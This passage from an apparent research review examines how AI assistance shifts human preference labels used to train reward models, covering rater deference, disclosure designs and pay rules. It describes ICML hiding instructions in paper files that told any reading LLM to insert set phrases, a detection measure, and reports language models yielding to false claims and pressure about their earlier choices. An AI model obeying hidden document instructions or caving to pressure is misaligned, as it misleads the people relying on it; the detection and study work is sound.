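None of these studies tested a course that teaches raters to spot an assistant's errors. Beck and colleagues came closest by making the first three suggestions wrong for half of the participants and correct for the rest. The early errors made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven suggestions. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate 10 percent also had no effect. Larger rewards might work, though they can't help raters who don't know enough to see the error. Training that tells people which suggestions were wrong, and why, is more promising, but these studies didn't test it.

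Raters' deference does no harm on items where the developer uses the AI system's verdict anyway, so routing, the rule in hybridization that decides whose judgment to take on each item, might offer a way around the problem. But routing needs a signal of when to trust the system, and confidence, which worked in the fact-checking study, is often a poor guide to where a system is wrong. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of estimating GPT-5-mini's confidence on the three sets of deception transcripts, and all of them were close to chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

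Shi and colleagues also had trouble with confident errors. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer all five times it was asked. One routing rule then kept Sonnet's answer even when all the human raters agreed on the correct one, and this alone blocked 39 corrections. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater, the best rule for each combination still averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Even that comparison favors routing, because the researchers picked the best rule after seeing the test results.

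Over the whole test set, routing did produce small gains. The best rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0 percent to 68.0 with unassisted labels and 67.5 with labels from raters who had seen candidate answers. For Gemini, accuracy rose from 64.9 percent to 65.7 with unassisted labels and 66.2 with labels from raters helped by smaller questions. Assisted labels were slightly worse than unassisted ones for Sonnet and slightly better for Gemini. Every gain was far below what an oracle could have achieved.

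In a separate analysis of individual raters, Shi and colleagues found that routing removed most of the benefit of assistance on items the AI system had right, because the routing rule already used the system's answer on 60 to 70 percent of items. Some of the harm remained on items the system had wrong. On those items, combining Sonnet with raters who had seen its candidate answers was 7.2 points less accurate than combining it with unassisted raters. For Gemini the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Raters who had Gemini's help were also more confident than unassisted raters, so the rule chose their answers more often. Developers who plan to combine human and AI judgments therefore have reason not to show raters the AI system's answers, at least until the raters have given their own.

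## Assistance on questions of taste and value

When two answers to the headache question both give the correct dose and differ only in tone, an assistant has no factual mistake to correct. Suppose 60 of 100 unassisted raters prefer the warmer answer, and 90 of 100 choose it once an assistant recommends it. The developer can't consult a leaflet or an expert to find out which set of labels is better. To call the shift an improvement, the developer needs another standard, such as the company's style guide or the wishes of the person who asked the question.

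In the Bradley–Terry model, the shift raises the score gap from about 0.4 to about 2.2, so the reward model would learn a strong preference from people who are divided. A developer who wanted to measure that division would need all 40 dissenting labels, but the assistant has removed 30 of them.

### An experiment with suggested tags

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured how much suggestions change labels when several answers are reasonable. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before they collected data. Crowdworkers tagged text rather than comparing answers. They read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 tags applied to each. One tag marked speakers who based their decision about vaccination on data. In a preliminary test, agreement among people working alone was low or medium.

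Five people tagged each excerpt in each condition. One group worked without AI suggestions, and three groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list labeled as coming from AI, or highlighted options. The researchers repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and with a second set of conversations from Boston. The preprint, which gives the detailed results, reports 410 raters and more than 7,000 annotations, while the published abstract of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports 350 raters and 7,000 annotations.

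Raters took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, although the researchers had expected the suggestions to save time. On the New York excerpts, unassisted raters took an average of 54 seconds each, while assisted raters took between 66 and 79. The assisted raters also had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions, which may explain the difference. They felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community better, but they did only about as well as unassisted raters on questions that checked basic understanding.

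The labels changed much more. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's suggested tags that raters also chose, by how many of the five raters had to agree. The ranges cover the three ways of displaying the suggestions.

| Raters choosing the tag | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40 | 81–87 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24 | 56–65 |
| All 5 | 8 | 28–38 |

Full agreement was most common when the interface highlighted the suggested tags. Naming AI as the source seems to have made little difference, since all the displays gave similar results at the usual threshold of three raters. A developer therefore can't assume that raters will discount advice because they know it comes from AI.

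A shift of this size can change what a dataset appears to show about people. Unassisted majorities applied the tag about basing decisions on data to 4 excerpts, while majorities who had seen GPT-4's plain list applied it to 19. A health department relying on the second set of labels would think that data mattered far more to these residents than a department relying on the first.

The assisted labels may still be better in some respects. With 20 tags to consider, unassisted raters can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion would remind them of it. Because the experiment used the unassisted majority as its reference, it can't distinguish raters who were reminded of a fitting tag from raters who deferred to GPT-4. The community workers who wrote the list of tags had also labeled quotations from the conversations. Comparing both groups' labels with theirs would have tested whether GPT-4's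 suggestions brought raters closer to what the tags were supposed to mean.

### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

The researchers next treated the raters' majority labels as the correct answers and scored GPT-4 and Llama against them. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's tags that are correct with the share of the correct tags it finds. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its suggestions had influenced the raters. On one tag, about trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

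GPT-4's tags were the same both times. Only the human labels had changed, so the higher score doesn't mean GPT-4 understood the conversations any better. The researchers acknowledge that nobody would deliberately test a model on labels it had influenced. They worry that developers will do it by accident, because labels that people have reviewed and approved look like independent human judgments.

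AI assistance can also distort comparisons between models when the labels are preferences. Suppose models X and Y each pick the answer that unassisted raters prefer on 60 of 100 pairs about tone, and Y is equally likely to agree with the raters whether or not X does. X then advises the raters, who switch to X's choice on half of the 40 pairs where they would have disagreed with it. X's score rises to 80. Of the 20 pairs whose labels changed, Y matched the old label on 12 and matches the new label on the other 8, so its score falls to 56. The models now appear to be 24 points apart, although they agree with unassisted raters equally often.

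In practice, Y's choices may partly resemble X's. GPT-4's and Llama's tags agreed with an F1 score of 0.62, higher than either model's agreement with the unassisted raters. Labels made with GPT-4's help would therefore probably inflate Llama's score as well as GPT-4's. A model whose choices resemble those of unassisted people is most at risk of an unfairly low score.

### Guessing what someone else preferred

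One possible standard for taste is the preference of the person who was in the conversation. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected such preferences from 11 American adults, who held 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money, politics and hobbies. Afterwards, for each turn, the participants answered yes-or-no questions about how the chatbot had behaved and how they would have liked it to behave, and the chatbot used their answers to write a second reply. Each participant then wrote an ideal reply and compared the three replies in pairs.

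Shi and colleagues turned these comparisons into 800 items for their study of assisted raters. They asked raters which of two replies they preferred and counted a choice as correct if it matched the original participant's, so a rater who honestly preferred the other reply was marked wrong.

On the 412 items in the test set, the majority of three unassisted raters matched the participant 46.1 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent for groups that saw candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44.7 percent for groups that worked through smaller questions from Gemini. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the study shows neither a benefit nor a harm. No group did clearly better than a coin toss, which would have matched half the time, and Sonnet alone reached only 53.4 percent.

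This is probably partly because the raters did not see the earlier conversation, which had shaped what the participant wanted. In the original benchmark, models could read the conversation up to that point, and the best of 11, Claude Opus 4.7, ordered pairs of replies correctly 64.6 percent of the time. That test used a different mix of pairs, so the gap shows only roughly how much the context helps. Several weaker models in the benchmark tended to rank replies in the opposite order from the participants.

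Although average accuracy barely moved, Sonnet's advice seems to have affected raters' choices. When its top candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, only 16 percent of the raters who chose a candidate picked the right one. The published counts imply that, without assistance, the majority matched the participant on about 36 percent of the test items that Sonnet got wrong. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for individual raters and the second is for majorities. But the gap suggests that raters adopted Sonnet's taste even where it differed from the participant's.

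One item shows how this can happen. A user asked whether studies had found that music could have bad effects on hormones. Both replies made the same four numbered points. Reply A ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie, while reply B added a general introduction and closing paragraph. The participant preferred A, as did all three unassisted raters, each with 50 percent confidence.

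Sonnet wrote candidate answers in which B's fuller introduction and conclusion were a strength and A's question about a movie was out of place without prior context. All three raters who saw them chose B. Gemini wrote a question on whether the user's message mentioned a movie and filled in "no", wrote another on whether A contained an irrelevant or invented reference and filled in "yes", then filled in B as the better reply. All three of its raters also chose B, and one was completely confident.

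Presumably the user had mentioned the movie earlier, and A's question showed that the chatbot remembered. Both assistants treated the missing context as a fault in the reply. The unassisted raters couldn't see the earlier messages either, but they may have guessed the question had a reason, or just liked it. Shi and colleagues point out that the item isn't evidence that the assisted raters reasoned badly, since B was a sensible choice given what was on the screen. They picked this example because the two groups disagreed completely, so it isn't typical.

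In another of their examples, Gemini chose both the standard for comparing two replies and the reply that best met it. A user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. One reply discussed this and ended with a question, while the other began by assuring the user that the concern was valid and widely shared. Gemini asked which reply offered "more empathetic and detailed validation" and filled in the second as the answer. All three raters who had this help chose the second reply, although the participant and all three unassisted raters had preferred the first. Gemini's answer may well have been correct, but it was useful only if the user wanted validation more than a discussion.

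### Preferences made in the asking

A rater may not have a preference until someone asks for one, but these comparisons treat the unassisted label as an existing preference that the assistant disturbs. If the rater had no earlier preference, there is no special reason to treat the unassisted label as their real view, and a developer who bans assistance may be trying to protect a preference that didn't exist.

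*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) bases a version of this objection on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the respondents answer without having an opinion. Constructed preferences are a less extreme case. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often assemble a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, which is why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" can lead them to different choices.

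Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two existing datasets by finding raters who had judged the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, one rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a routine greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classify this case as a non-attitude. Another rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers classify this case as a constructed preference, since the reply could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive.

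In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. In 281 cases, the same person rated two requests that differed only in wording. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

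So instability is common, but most repeated judgments were fairly consistent. The figures also come from scores, and people may use a 100-point scale erratically while still knowing which of two replies they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect less stable preferences on questions about values, such as political neutrality or emotional support, where an assistant's advice is also hardest to check.

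A developer might try to solve the problem by removing inconsistent raters. In PluriHarms, doing so reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of requests, because the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. The scale itself may explain part of this difference. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever the reason, so the filter may select strict raters as well as thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

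### Choices that raters don't notice losing

Some evidence comes from research on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

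*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this method to preference labels. Fifty people recruited through Prolific read pairs of AI responses, chose the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page displayed the rejected response and stated that the participant had selected it. The page did not show the response they had actually chosen or any A or B label. Participants detected 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

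One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the better one, which was about the planet Venus. The participant then saw the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the written reason for the label praised that response as specific and accurate.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the original choice than the low detection rate suggests. Wu made the swap after the participant had chosen, so a failure to notice it may reflect poor memory for unfamiliar text, or trust in the website. Some participants probably noticed and didn't object, since 40 percent showed some sign of awareness, and nine people who reported no swap during the task later described one. Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again to find out whether their choices were arbitrary.

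The experiment does show that many people will accept and defend a judgment that someone else attributes to them. Wu cites earlier studies in which the effect lasted. People's later choices between faces followed the false feedback, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. Verdict assistance doesn't lie to raters about what they chose, but if people can adopt a preference because they believe they already stated it, a persuasive recommendation could plausibly have a similar effect.

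Replacing human raters with AI systems would not avoid this problem. Wu calmly but falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5 percent of the false statements when it could see its reasoning, and 51.7 percent when it could see only its choice. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, the median model gave in 91.4 percent of the time.

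### Whether instability favors more help or less

Someone who wants unassisted labels can accept all of this evidence and draw the opposite conclusion. If raters form their preferences during the task, whatever is on the screen helps shape them, so the developer should be more careful about what appears there. Suppose that of 100 raters, 40 firmly prefer a warm answer, 20 firmly prefer a blunt one, and 40 have no view. If the undecided raters split evenly, the warm answer wins by 60 to 40. If an assistant recommends the blunt answer and persuades all the undecided raters but no one else, the blunt answer wins by 60 to 40.

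Wu's tests of reward models suggest that close calls like these strongly affect training. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal the reward models learned, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Assistance wouldn't reverse every close label, so its effect should be smaller. But a developer could easily miss it. When Wu reversed a random 10 percent of labels, the reward models' accuracy, the usual measure of their quality, fell by less than one percentage point.

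No way of asking for a preference is neutral, because the order of the two answers, the layout of the page and the wording of the question influence even unassisted raters. A developer can largely cancel out the effect of order by showing half the raters answer A first and the other half answer B first, but this doesn't work for a recommendation that everyone sees. Giving half the raters the best case for a warm answer and the other half the best case for a blunt one would be closer to randomizing the order, though one case might be more persuasive.

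The argument for limiting an assistant's influence is therefore strong where raters have weak preferences, but much weaker for non-attitudes, where they have no preference at all. Without an assistant, the rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would still give noisy labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight. A developer could also let raters report no preference, which would leave fewer undecided raters whose labels an assistant could change.

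Constructed preferences are a harder case, because help might lead a rater to a view that they keep. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference that could serve as a test, including stability over time and across different wordings. The developer would have to repeat the question without the assistant, because raters who copied the same verdict every time would also give stable answers. If a rater still gave the assisted answer a week later, when the question was worded differently, it would be more reasonable to call that answer their own. Neither Shi and colleagues nor the tagging experiment tested this.

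Help with forming a preference also doesn't have to include a recommendation. Participants in AttuneBench said how they wanted the chatbot to behave and wrote their own reply before choosing between the finished versions, so they had a chance to work out what they wanted first. GPT-4o-mini still had some influence on what they considered, because it suggested which of the 36 yes-or-no questions were relevant to each turn. Participants could change its selection, but Lubrano and colleagues had introduced it so that participants wouldn't have to read the whole list.

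## Designs that permit, declare and record assistance

A developer has to know which raters had help and what they saw to find out whether a rater still holds an assisted preference a week later, or whether a critique corrected a fact or changed the rater's priorities. Researchers who collect data online often have to guess. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 120 gave a view on acceptable uses. Of those 120, 50.8 percent accepted LLM help in part, another 33.3 percent accepted it in studies of LLM use itself, and 11.7 percent never accepted it.

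Of the 44 respondents who had seen LLM use in their own data, 56.8 percent excluded the affected responses, 27.3 percent kept them with a flag, 25.0 percent set them aside for separate analysis, and 13.6 percent kept them without any special treatment. Some used more than one approach. Only one of the 44 had explicitly allowed AI use. The others mostly relied on signs such as writing style or implausible speed, so many of the flags probably recorded a suspicion. The respondents were volunteers, and researchers who worry about LLM use were more likely to take part.

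For studies that allow some AI help, Velutharambath and colleagues advise giving workers concrete examples of permitted and forbidden uses and requiring them to disclose how they used AI. They also suggest light monitoring, such as interaction logs, to help interpret the data rather than to exclude people. Researchers can then check whether their findings hold across levels of reported assistance.

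### A record for one label

A record of AI assistance is more useful if it describes the help, what the rater did before and after it, and why. A checkbox marked "AI used" would not distinguish a rater who had a word translated from one who copied the AI's verdict. The table shows a fuller record for an invented rater who judged the medication pair with a critique panel in the rating interface.

| Field | Entry |
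|---|---|
| Tool and version | Built-in critique panel, version 3.2 |
| Kind of help | Critique |
| Verdict shown | No |
| Text shown | "Answer A gives a daily maximum of 6 grams. The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams. Answer B does not mention the headache." |
| Moment opened | 48 seconds after the answers appeared |
| Label before help | A slightly better (at 42 seconds) |
| Label after help | B much better (at 83 seconds) |
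| Rater's own account | "I didn't know the limit. I still think A is friendlier." |

Recording the model version matters because providers often replace their models. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of LLM use in online surveys, notes that every major provider released new models between the study's data collection and the end of its analysis. If an update makes the critique panel judge warm answers more harshly, a developer with version numbers can find the affected labels.

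The panel gave no verdict, but a critique can strongly imply one, so keeping the text lets the developer reclassify the help later. The timestamps show whether the rater chose a label before seeing the critique and then had time to read it. If the final label had come two seconds after the panel opened, the critique probably would not have caused the switch.

The rater's account here points to a factual correction, because their view of A's tone did not change. Such accounts are weaker evidence than the two labels, since people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment gave reasons for choices they had never made. But an account is sometimes the only evidence that a rater switched because the critique persuaded them that accuracy matters more than warmth.

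If the rater had consulted a chatbot in another tab, the developer would depend on the rater for most of these entries. The rater might remember the tool and its verdict but not the version, and would have to paste in the exchange to supply the text. A record should distinguish "no help" from "not known" so that raters who skip the question are not counted as unassisted.

### Help that supplies the answer

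*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes kinds of help by whether the AI system supplied or materially added to what a study is meant to measure. This test is easier to apply than a general distinction between minor and major use. Supplying a rating, choice, opinion or partial answer counts as this kind of help, but explaining the instructions doesn't, and neither does translating or editing an answer whose substance the worker had already supplied.

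Whether assistance informs a rater's preference label or practically decides it depends on the question the rater is asked. Suppose an assistant quotes the 4-gram limit from a patient leaflet. A rater asked which answer is better overall still has to weigh the dose against the tone, but if the developer asks only whether answer A's dose is correct, the quotation practically answers the question. A critique is a borderline case in an overall comparison, because it evaluates each answer without naming a winner. The developer therefore has to classify help separately for each question, preferably before collecting the labels.

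Some cases remain doubtful even with written instructions. The researchers used an LLM to classify the exchanges, and one researcher checked 100 submissions by hand. The LLM and the researcher agreed on whether ChatGPT had contributed a response in 88 of them.

The study's main finding is that such help was rare. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users and matched them with 712,930 submissions on Prolific. ChatGPT contributed a response to 1.0 percent of the submissions, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of those. The researchers may have missed help from other chatbots, which three-quarters of the workers also used, and they couldn't confirm that workers submitted what ChatGPT wrote. The study covers every kind of task on Prolific, so it doesn't contradict the much higher rates that Veselovsky and colleagues found for summaries. Assistance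 was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, so workers may be more tempted to use ChatGPT for careful comparisons of long answers than for the average survey.

About half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, rating or other bounded answer, so workers do use chatbots for the kind of response that a preference label requires. In 40 percent of assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. Asking about assistance after each comparison, rather than once at the end of a session of 50, could identify the label that such an exchange influenced.

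### Four collection designs

With open disclosure, raters may use outside tools and report them. This takes little effort to set up and shows which tools people choose, but a five-second question about each comparison adds about 17 minutes to a day of 200 comparisons. More seriously, raters who seek help may differ from those who don't.

Suppose 100 raters judge the medication pair, and 27 would choose B without help. Thirty of the 100 consult a critique, including 20 who already suspected the dose and would have chosen B anyway. After reading it, 28 of the 30 choose B, compared with 7 of the 70 who work alone. The critique changed 8 choices among the 30 people who used it, but comparing the declared labels would suggest that it raised support for B from 10 to 93 percent.

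A study that provides the assistant and logs its use has a record of the exact text and when each rater opened it, so it doesn't depend on raters' memory or honesty. An assistant with logs costs more to build than a disclosure question, although free tools can reduce the expense. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, for example, ran both its unassisted condition and its suggested tags on Potato, an open-source labeling interface. Logs don't show whether a rater read the text or had a second chatbot open. If raters decide when to open the assistant, comparing those who used it with those who didn't is as misleading as it is with open disclosure.

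A third design, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, collects one judgment before help and another after it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a version of this design for AI advice. People made a prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read the AI system's prediction and explanation, identified the highlighted features to show that they had read the explanation, and made a final prediction. For the medication pair, this design would let researchers distinguish the 20 raters who chose B both times from the 8 who switched.

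Recording a first label also preserves the unassisted answer, as Shi and colleagues hoped when they suggested it. But asking for a first label may affect the second. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI panel until a professional has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence and a confidence level. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make people stick with a wrong first answer. Raters could also take less care with the first label if they know they will get help and another chance.

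Confidence ratings help explain who switches to an AI system's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the system's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching. If a person at one confidence level had an even chance of switching, a person one level higher would have about a 37 percent chance. The analysis was exploratory and had only 27 participants. If the pattern holds for preferences, assistance should mostly change the labels of people who were unsure.

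Recording only a choice between A and B would also hide partial shifts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' estimates before and after they saw an AI system's. On a scale where 0 means keeping the first estimate and 1 means adopting the system's, they averaged 0.51. Time pressure seemed to increase the shift, and raters paid by the comparison may be working under time pressure too. A rater who moves from "A much better" to "A slightly better" has also responded to the assistant, so the developer should record the strength of preference before and after assistance.

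Some raters would change their minds on a second reading even without help. If 5 in 100 do so, their changes will look like effects of the assistance in a design that compares judgments made before and after it. Researchers can correct for this by adding a comparison group that judges twice without assistance.

In the fourth design, the software randomly decides which raters can see the assistant's help, or on which items. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a difference between their labels is good evidence of the assistant's average effect. In the example with 100 raters, about 27 percent of raters without access to the critique would choose B, compared with about 35 percent of those with access, only 30 percent of whom consult it. This design doesn't identify which individual labels changed, and the developer has to withhold help that might be useful from some raters. The comparison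 also fails if raters in the group without help use ChatGPT without disclosing it.

People can also avoid the experiment. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, randomized software developers' access to AI tools in its trials. It concluded that selection effects had obscured the true speedup, which could be much higher for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment, and it is now changing the design. Raters could likewise skip hard comparisons when the panel is unavailable, so the records should include the items they skip.

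| Design | What it reveals | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open disclosure | Tools that raters choose | Unreported help, the label before help | A question on every item |
| Provided assistant with logs | Exact text and timing | Outside tools, whether the rater read the text | Building and maintaining the assistant |
| Judgments before and after | Which labels changed | Changes that a second look alone would cause | Extra time, possible attachment to the first label |
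| Random assignment | The average effect of help | Which individual labels changed | Withholding help, raters who avoid the condition |

The designs work well together. A developer could log every annotator's use of a provided assistant, randomize access to it on a tenth of the items, and ask for a first judgment on part of that tenth. Every item would still need a disclosure question, because none of the other designs detects the use of a chatbot in another tab.

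### Whether people disclose AI use

Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* and found that the most common practice, followed by 16 of them, was to disclose AI use only when a client asked. Five disclosed it from the start, and three preferred never to disclose it. The rest decided case by case or presented AI as a supporting tool. In later surveys, 25.9 percent of clients expected workers to raise the subject themselves, but only 8.6 percent of workers said they would.

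Workers usually kept quiet about using AI for reasons other than fear. They compared it to ordinary office software and found it awkward to announce. Nearly two-thirds also believed that clients could usually recognize AI use, so some took a client's silence as consent. Clients were much less confident that they could recognize it. If a developer never asks about AI use, raters who don't intend to deceive anyone may therefore not report it.

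Workers and clients understood "minor" use differently, so asking about it wouldn't solve the problem. Workers regarded drafting emails as minor, while clients thought it depended on the recipient. Clients classed generating ideas as major, but many workers considered it minor if AI only helped with early brainstorming. When Hwang and colleagues showed clients' policies to another 100 workers, they most often misjudged whether specific uses were allowed under policies that permitted AI for "minor" or "major" tasks. Even "no AI" was ambiguous, since some clients who wrote it still allowed administrative uses or drafting.

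Asking raters about specific actions, as in "Did an AI tool tell you which answer was better?", avoids disagreement over which assistance is minor. A rater could easily think that asking a chatbot for "a quick second opinion" on the medication pair is minor, because it takes ten seconds and the rater makes the final click, but the developer considers it verdict assistance.

Freelancers depend on their relationships with clients, whereas raters do short tasks for companies they may never deal with directly, so survey platforms are a closer comparison. Evidence from these platforms suggests that even asking people directly misses much of their AI use. Xu and Malkin asked participants whether they had used AI and told them that the answer would not affect their pay. None of the 150 people on Prolific said yes, although the researchers suspected 8 percent of one group of 50, based on copying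 and pasting. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another platform for small online tasks, 38.8 percent of the 49 people who could copy and paste said yes, while the researchers suspected 83.7 percent. Some of those who said yes may have clicked carelessly. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, also found much more self-reported use on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific, so a disclosure rate from one platform is a poor guide to another.

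Anonymity may not make workers much more willing to disclose AI use. Sehgal and colleagues asked some Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3 percent said yes. Other workers reported only how many statements on a list were true, which let the researchers estimate the share who had used AI without learning any individual's answer. That estimate was 14.2 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet 68 percent of the workers who donated their ChatGPT histories had used it on a study at least once.

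Those donors were all weekly ChatGPT users, as were about 63 percent of the people surveyed. If the two groups behaved alike, at least 43 percent of the survey sample should have said yes. That estimate is rough because the groups weren't identical, but the gap between it and the survey result is large. One innocent explanation is that people forgot, since the donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each and someone who consulted ChatGPT on a few of them might not remember. This is another reason to ask raters after each item, while they still remember.

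### Separate rules for reviewers who want AI help

ICML, a large machine learning conference, offered its 2026 reviewers a choice of two policies. One prohibited LLMs. The other allowed reviewers to ask an LLM about background concepts, search for related work and polish their finished reviews, but not to ask for a summary or a list of strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers under the second policy could therefore get help understanding a paper but had to judge it themselves. A rating project might similarly let raters use an LLM for translation and search but not to choose their ratings.

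Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explained that a single rule would have alienated many people. In a small survey of past reviewers, about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred the permissive policy. Reviewers stated a preference, authors could require an LLM-free review, and the organizers assigned each reviewer a policy. They could make some assignments at random to see whether the two policies led to different scores.

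Giving reviewers a choice did not make all of them comply. The organizers hid instructions in each paper's file telling any LLM that read it to include two specific phrases in its review. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. That was about 1 percent of all reviews, but the method mostly caught people who gave an LLM the file and copied its output. The conference rejected 497 papers connected with these reviewers, a penalty its policy had warned of.

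The machine learning conference ICLR required authors and reviewers in 2026 to disclose LLM use, and said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. A developer could let raters choose between an assisted and an unassisted group, and ask both groups what they used. To measure how assistance affects labels, the developer would also need to assign raters at random in a separate comparison, since people who choose assistance may have different tastes from people who refuse it.

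### What a rule must say about pay and penalties

Disclosure is only attractive if it costs the rater less than silence. Suppose an item pays w, and a rater who hides AI help has a chance d of getting caught, losing the pay and suffering a further penalty F. Let L be what the rater loses by disclosing. A rater who cares only about money will disclose if

L < d(w + F)

If the developer refuses to pay for labels with declared help, an annotator who discloses loses the full payment, so L equals w. With pay of $1 and a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty beyond lost pay would have to exceed $19 before disclosing became the better choice. The real chance of getting caught may be lower. Among assisted submissions to studies that clearly prohibited AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 with a payment decision, and the researchers had paid for all of them. If annotators lose nothing by disclosing,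 even a small chance of losing $1 favors honesty.

Promising to pay for the current item doesn't reduce L to zero, because a declaration could still affect a worker's access to future work. This may be one reason none of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted using AI. They had recruited only people with approval rates above 98 percent, and other researchers set similar requirements. Someone with 100 submissions would no longer qualify after two rejections. A usable rule must therefore promise that a declaration won't lead to a rejection, a lower quality score or fewer invitations. Hwang and colleagues recommend such "safe harbors", along with a way to appeal.

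The promise should also cover forbidden help. In the freelance study, clients who banned AI expected workers to report violations, but workers tended to stay silent because a report would only prove their misconduct. If a rater on an unassisted task admits to having a chatbot pick the better answer, the developer can pay for the label, move it to the assisted data and ask someone else to judge the pair. If a share p of raters admit this, each usable unassisted label costs 1/(1 − p) times the normal price. That adds about 1 percent when p is 0.01 and 43 percent when p is 0.3.

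A rater could exploit this rule by delegating every item to AI, declaring it and collecting full pay. The rule can let the developer move raters who often use AI to assisted work at the same hourly rate, with notice and without taking back earlier pay. These moves might affect few people, because a few workers accounted for most of the assistance that Sehgal and colleagues observed. Hourly pay would also remove the reward for finishing faster with a chatbot.

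Penalties then apply to false declarations, and the rule has to define what counts as proof. Copying or pasting alone is not proof. Nearly 31 percent of the responses in Xu and Malkin's study included at least one copy or paste event, and they did not consider a single event enough to suspect LLM use. Even their stricter criteria could have flagged people who wrote their answers in another program and pasted them in. ICML could search reviews for planted phrases and have a person check every match, but a click on A or B contains no text to search. When the evidence falls short of proof, a developer can leave a doubtful label out of the unassisted data without accusing the rater or withholding pay.

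## Keeping assisted and unassisted labels apart in training and analysis

A developer needs to know the target label to decide which labels to correct, even with a perfect record of who used AI help. In the medication example, a critique cut support for the friendly answer from 73 to 27 percent. A developer studying ordinary readers would correct the assisted labels, while a developer who wants safe doses would correct the unassisted ones. Both could use the same data and formula, but the first correction would raise support for the friendly answer and the second would lower it.

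Sometimes the target is neither the assisted nor the unassisted label. A developer who wants to know what pharmacists would choose needs some labels from pharmacists, because the gap between assisted and unassisted raters doesn't show how far either group is from the pharmacists. In the examples below, the target is what raters would choose without help, as it might be when two correct answers differ in tone. If the target is what raters would choose with help, the same correction works with the two sets of labels swapped.

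### A term for assistance

The Bradley–Terry model can represent assistance with one extra term:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + z·d(A,B))))

Here z is 1 for an assisted label and 0 for an unassisted one, and d(A,B) is how far assistance moves the score gap toward A. The critique in the medication example changed a gap of about 1 in A's favor to about 1 in B's, so d was about −2. When a recommendation raised support for the warmer of two answers from 60 to 90 percent, d was about 1.8. After fitting the model, a developer aiming for unassisted judgments drops d and trains the chatbot on r alone.

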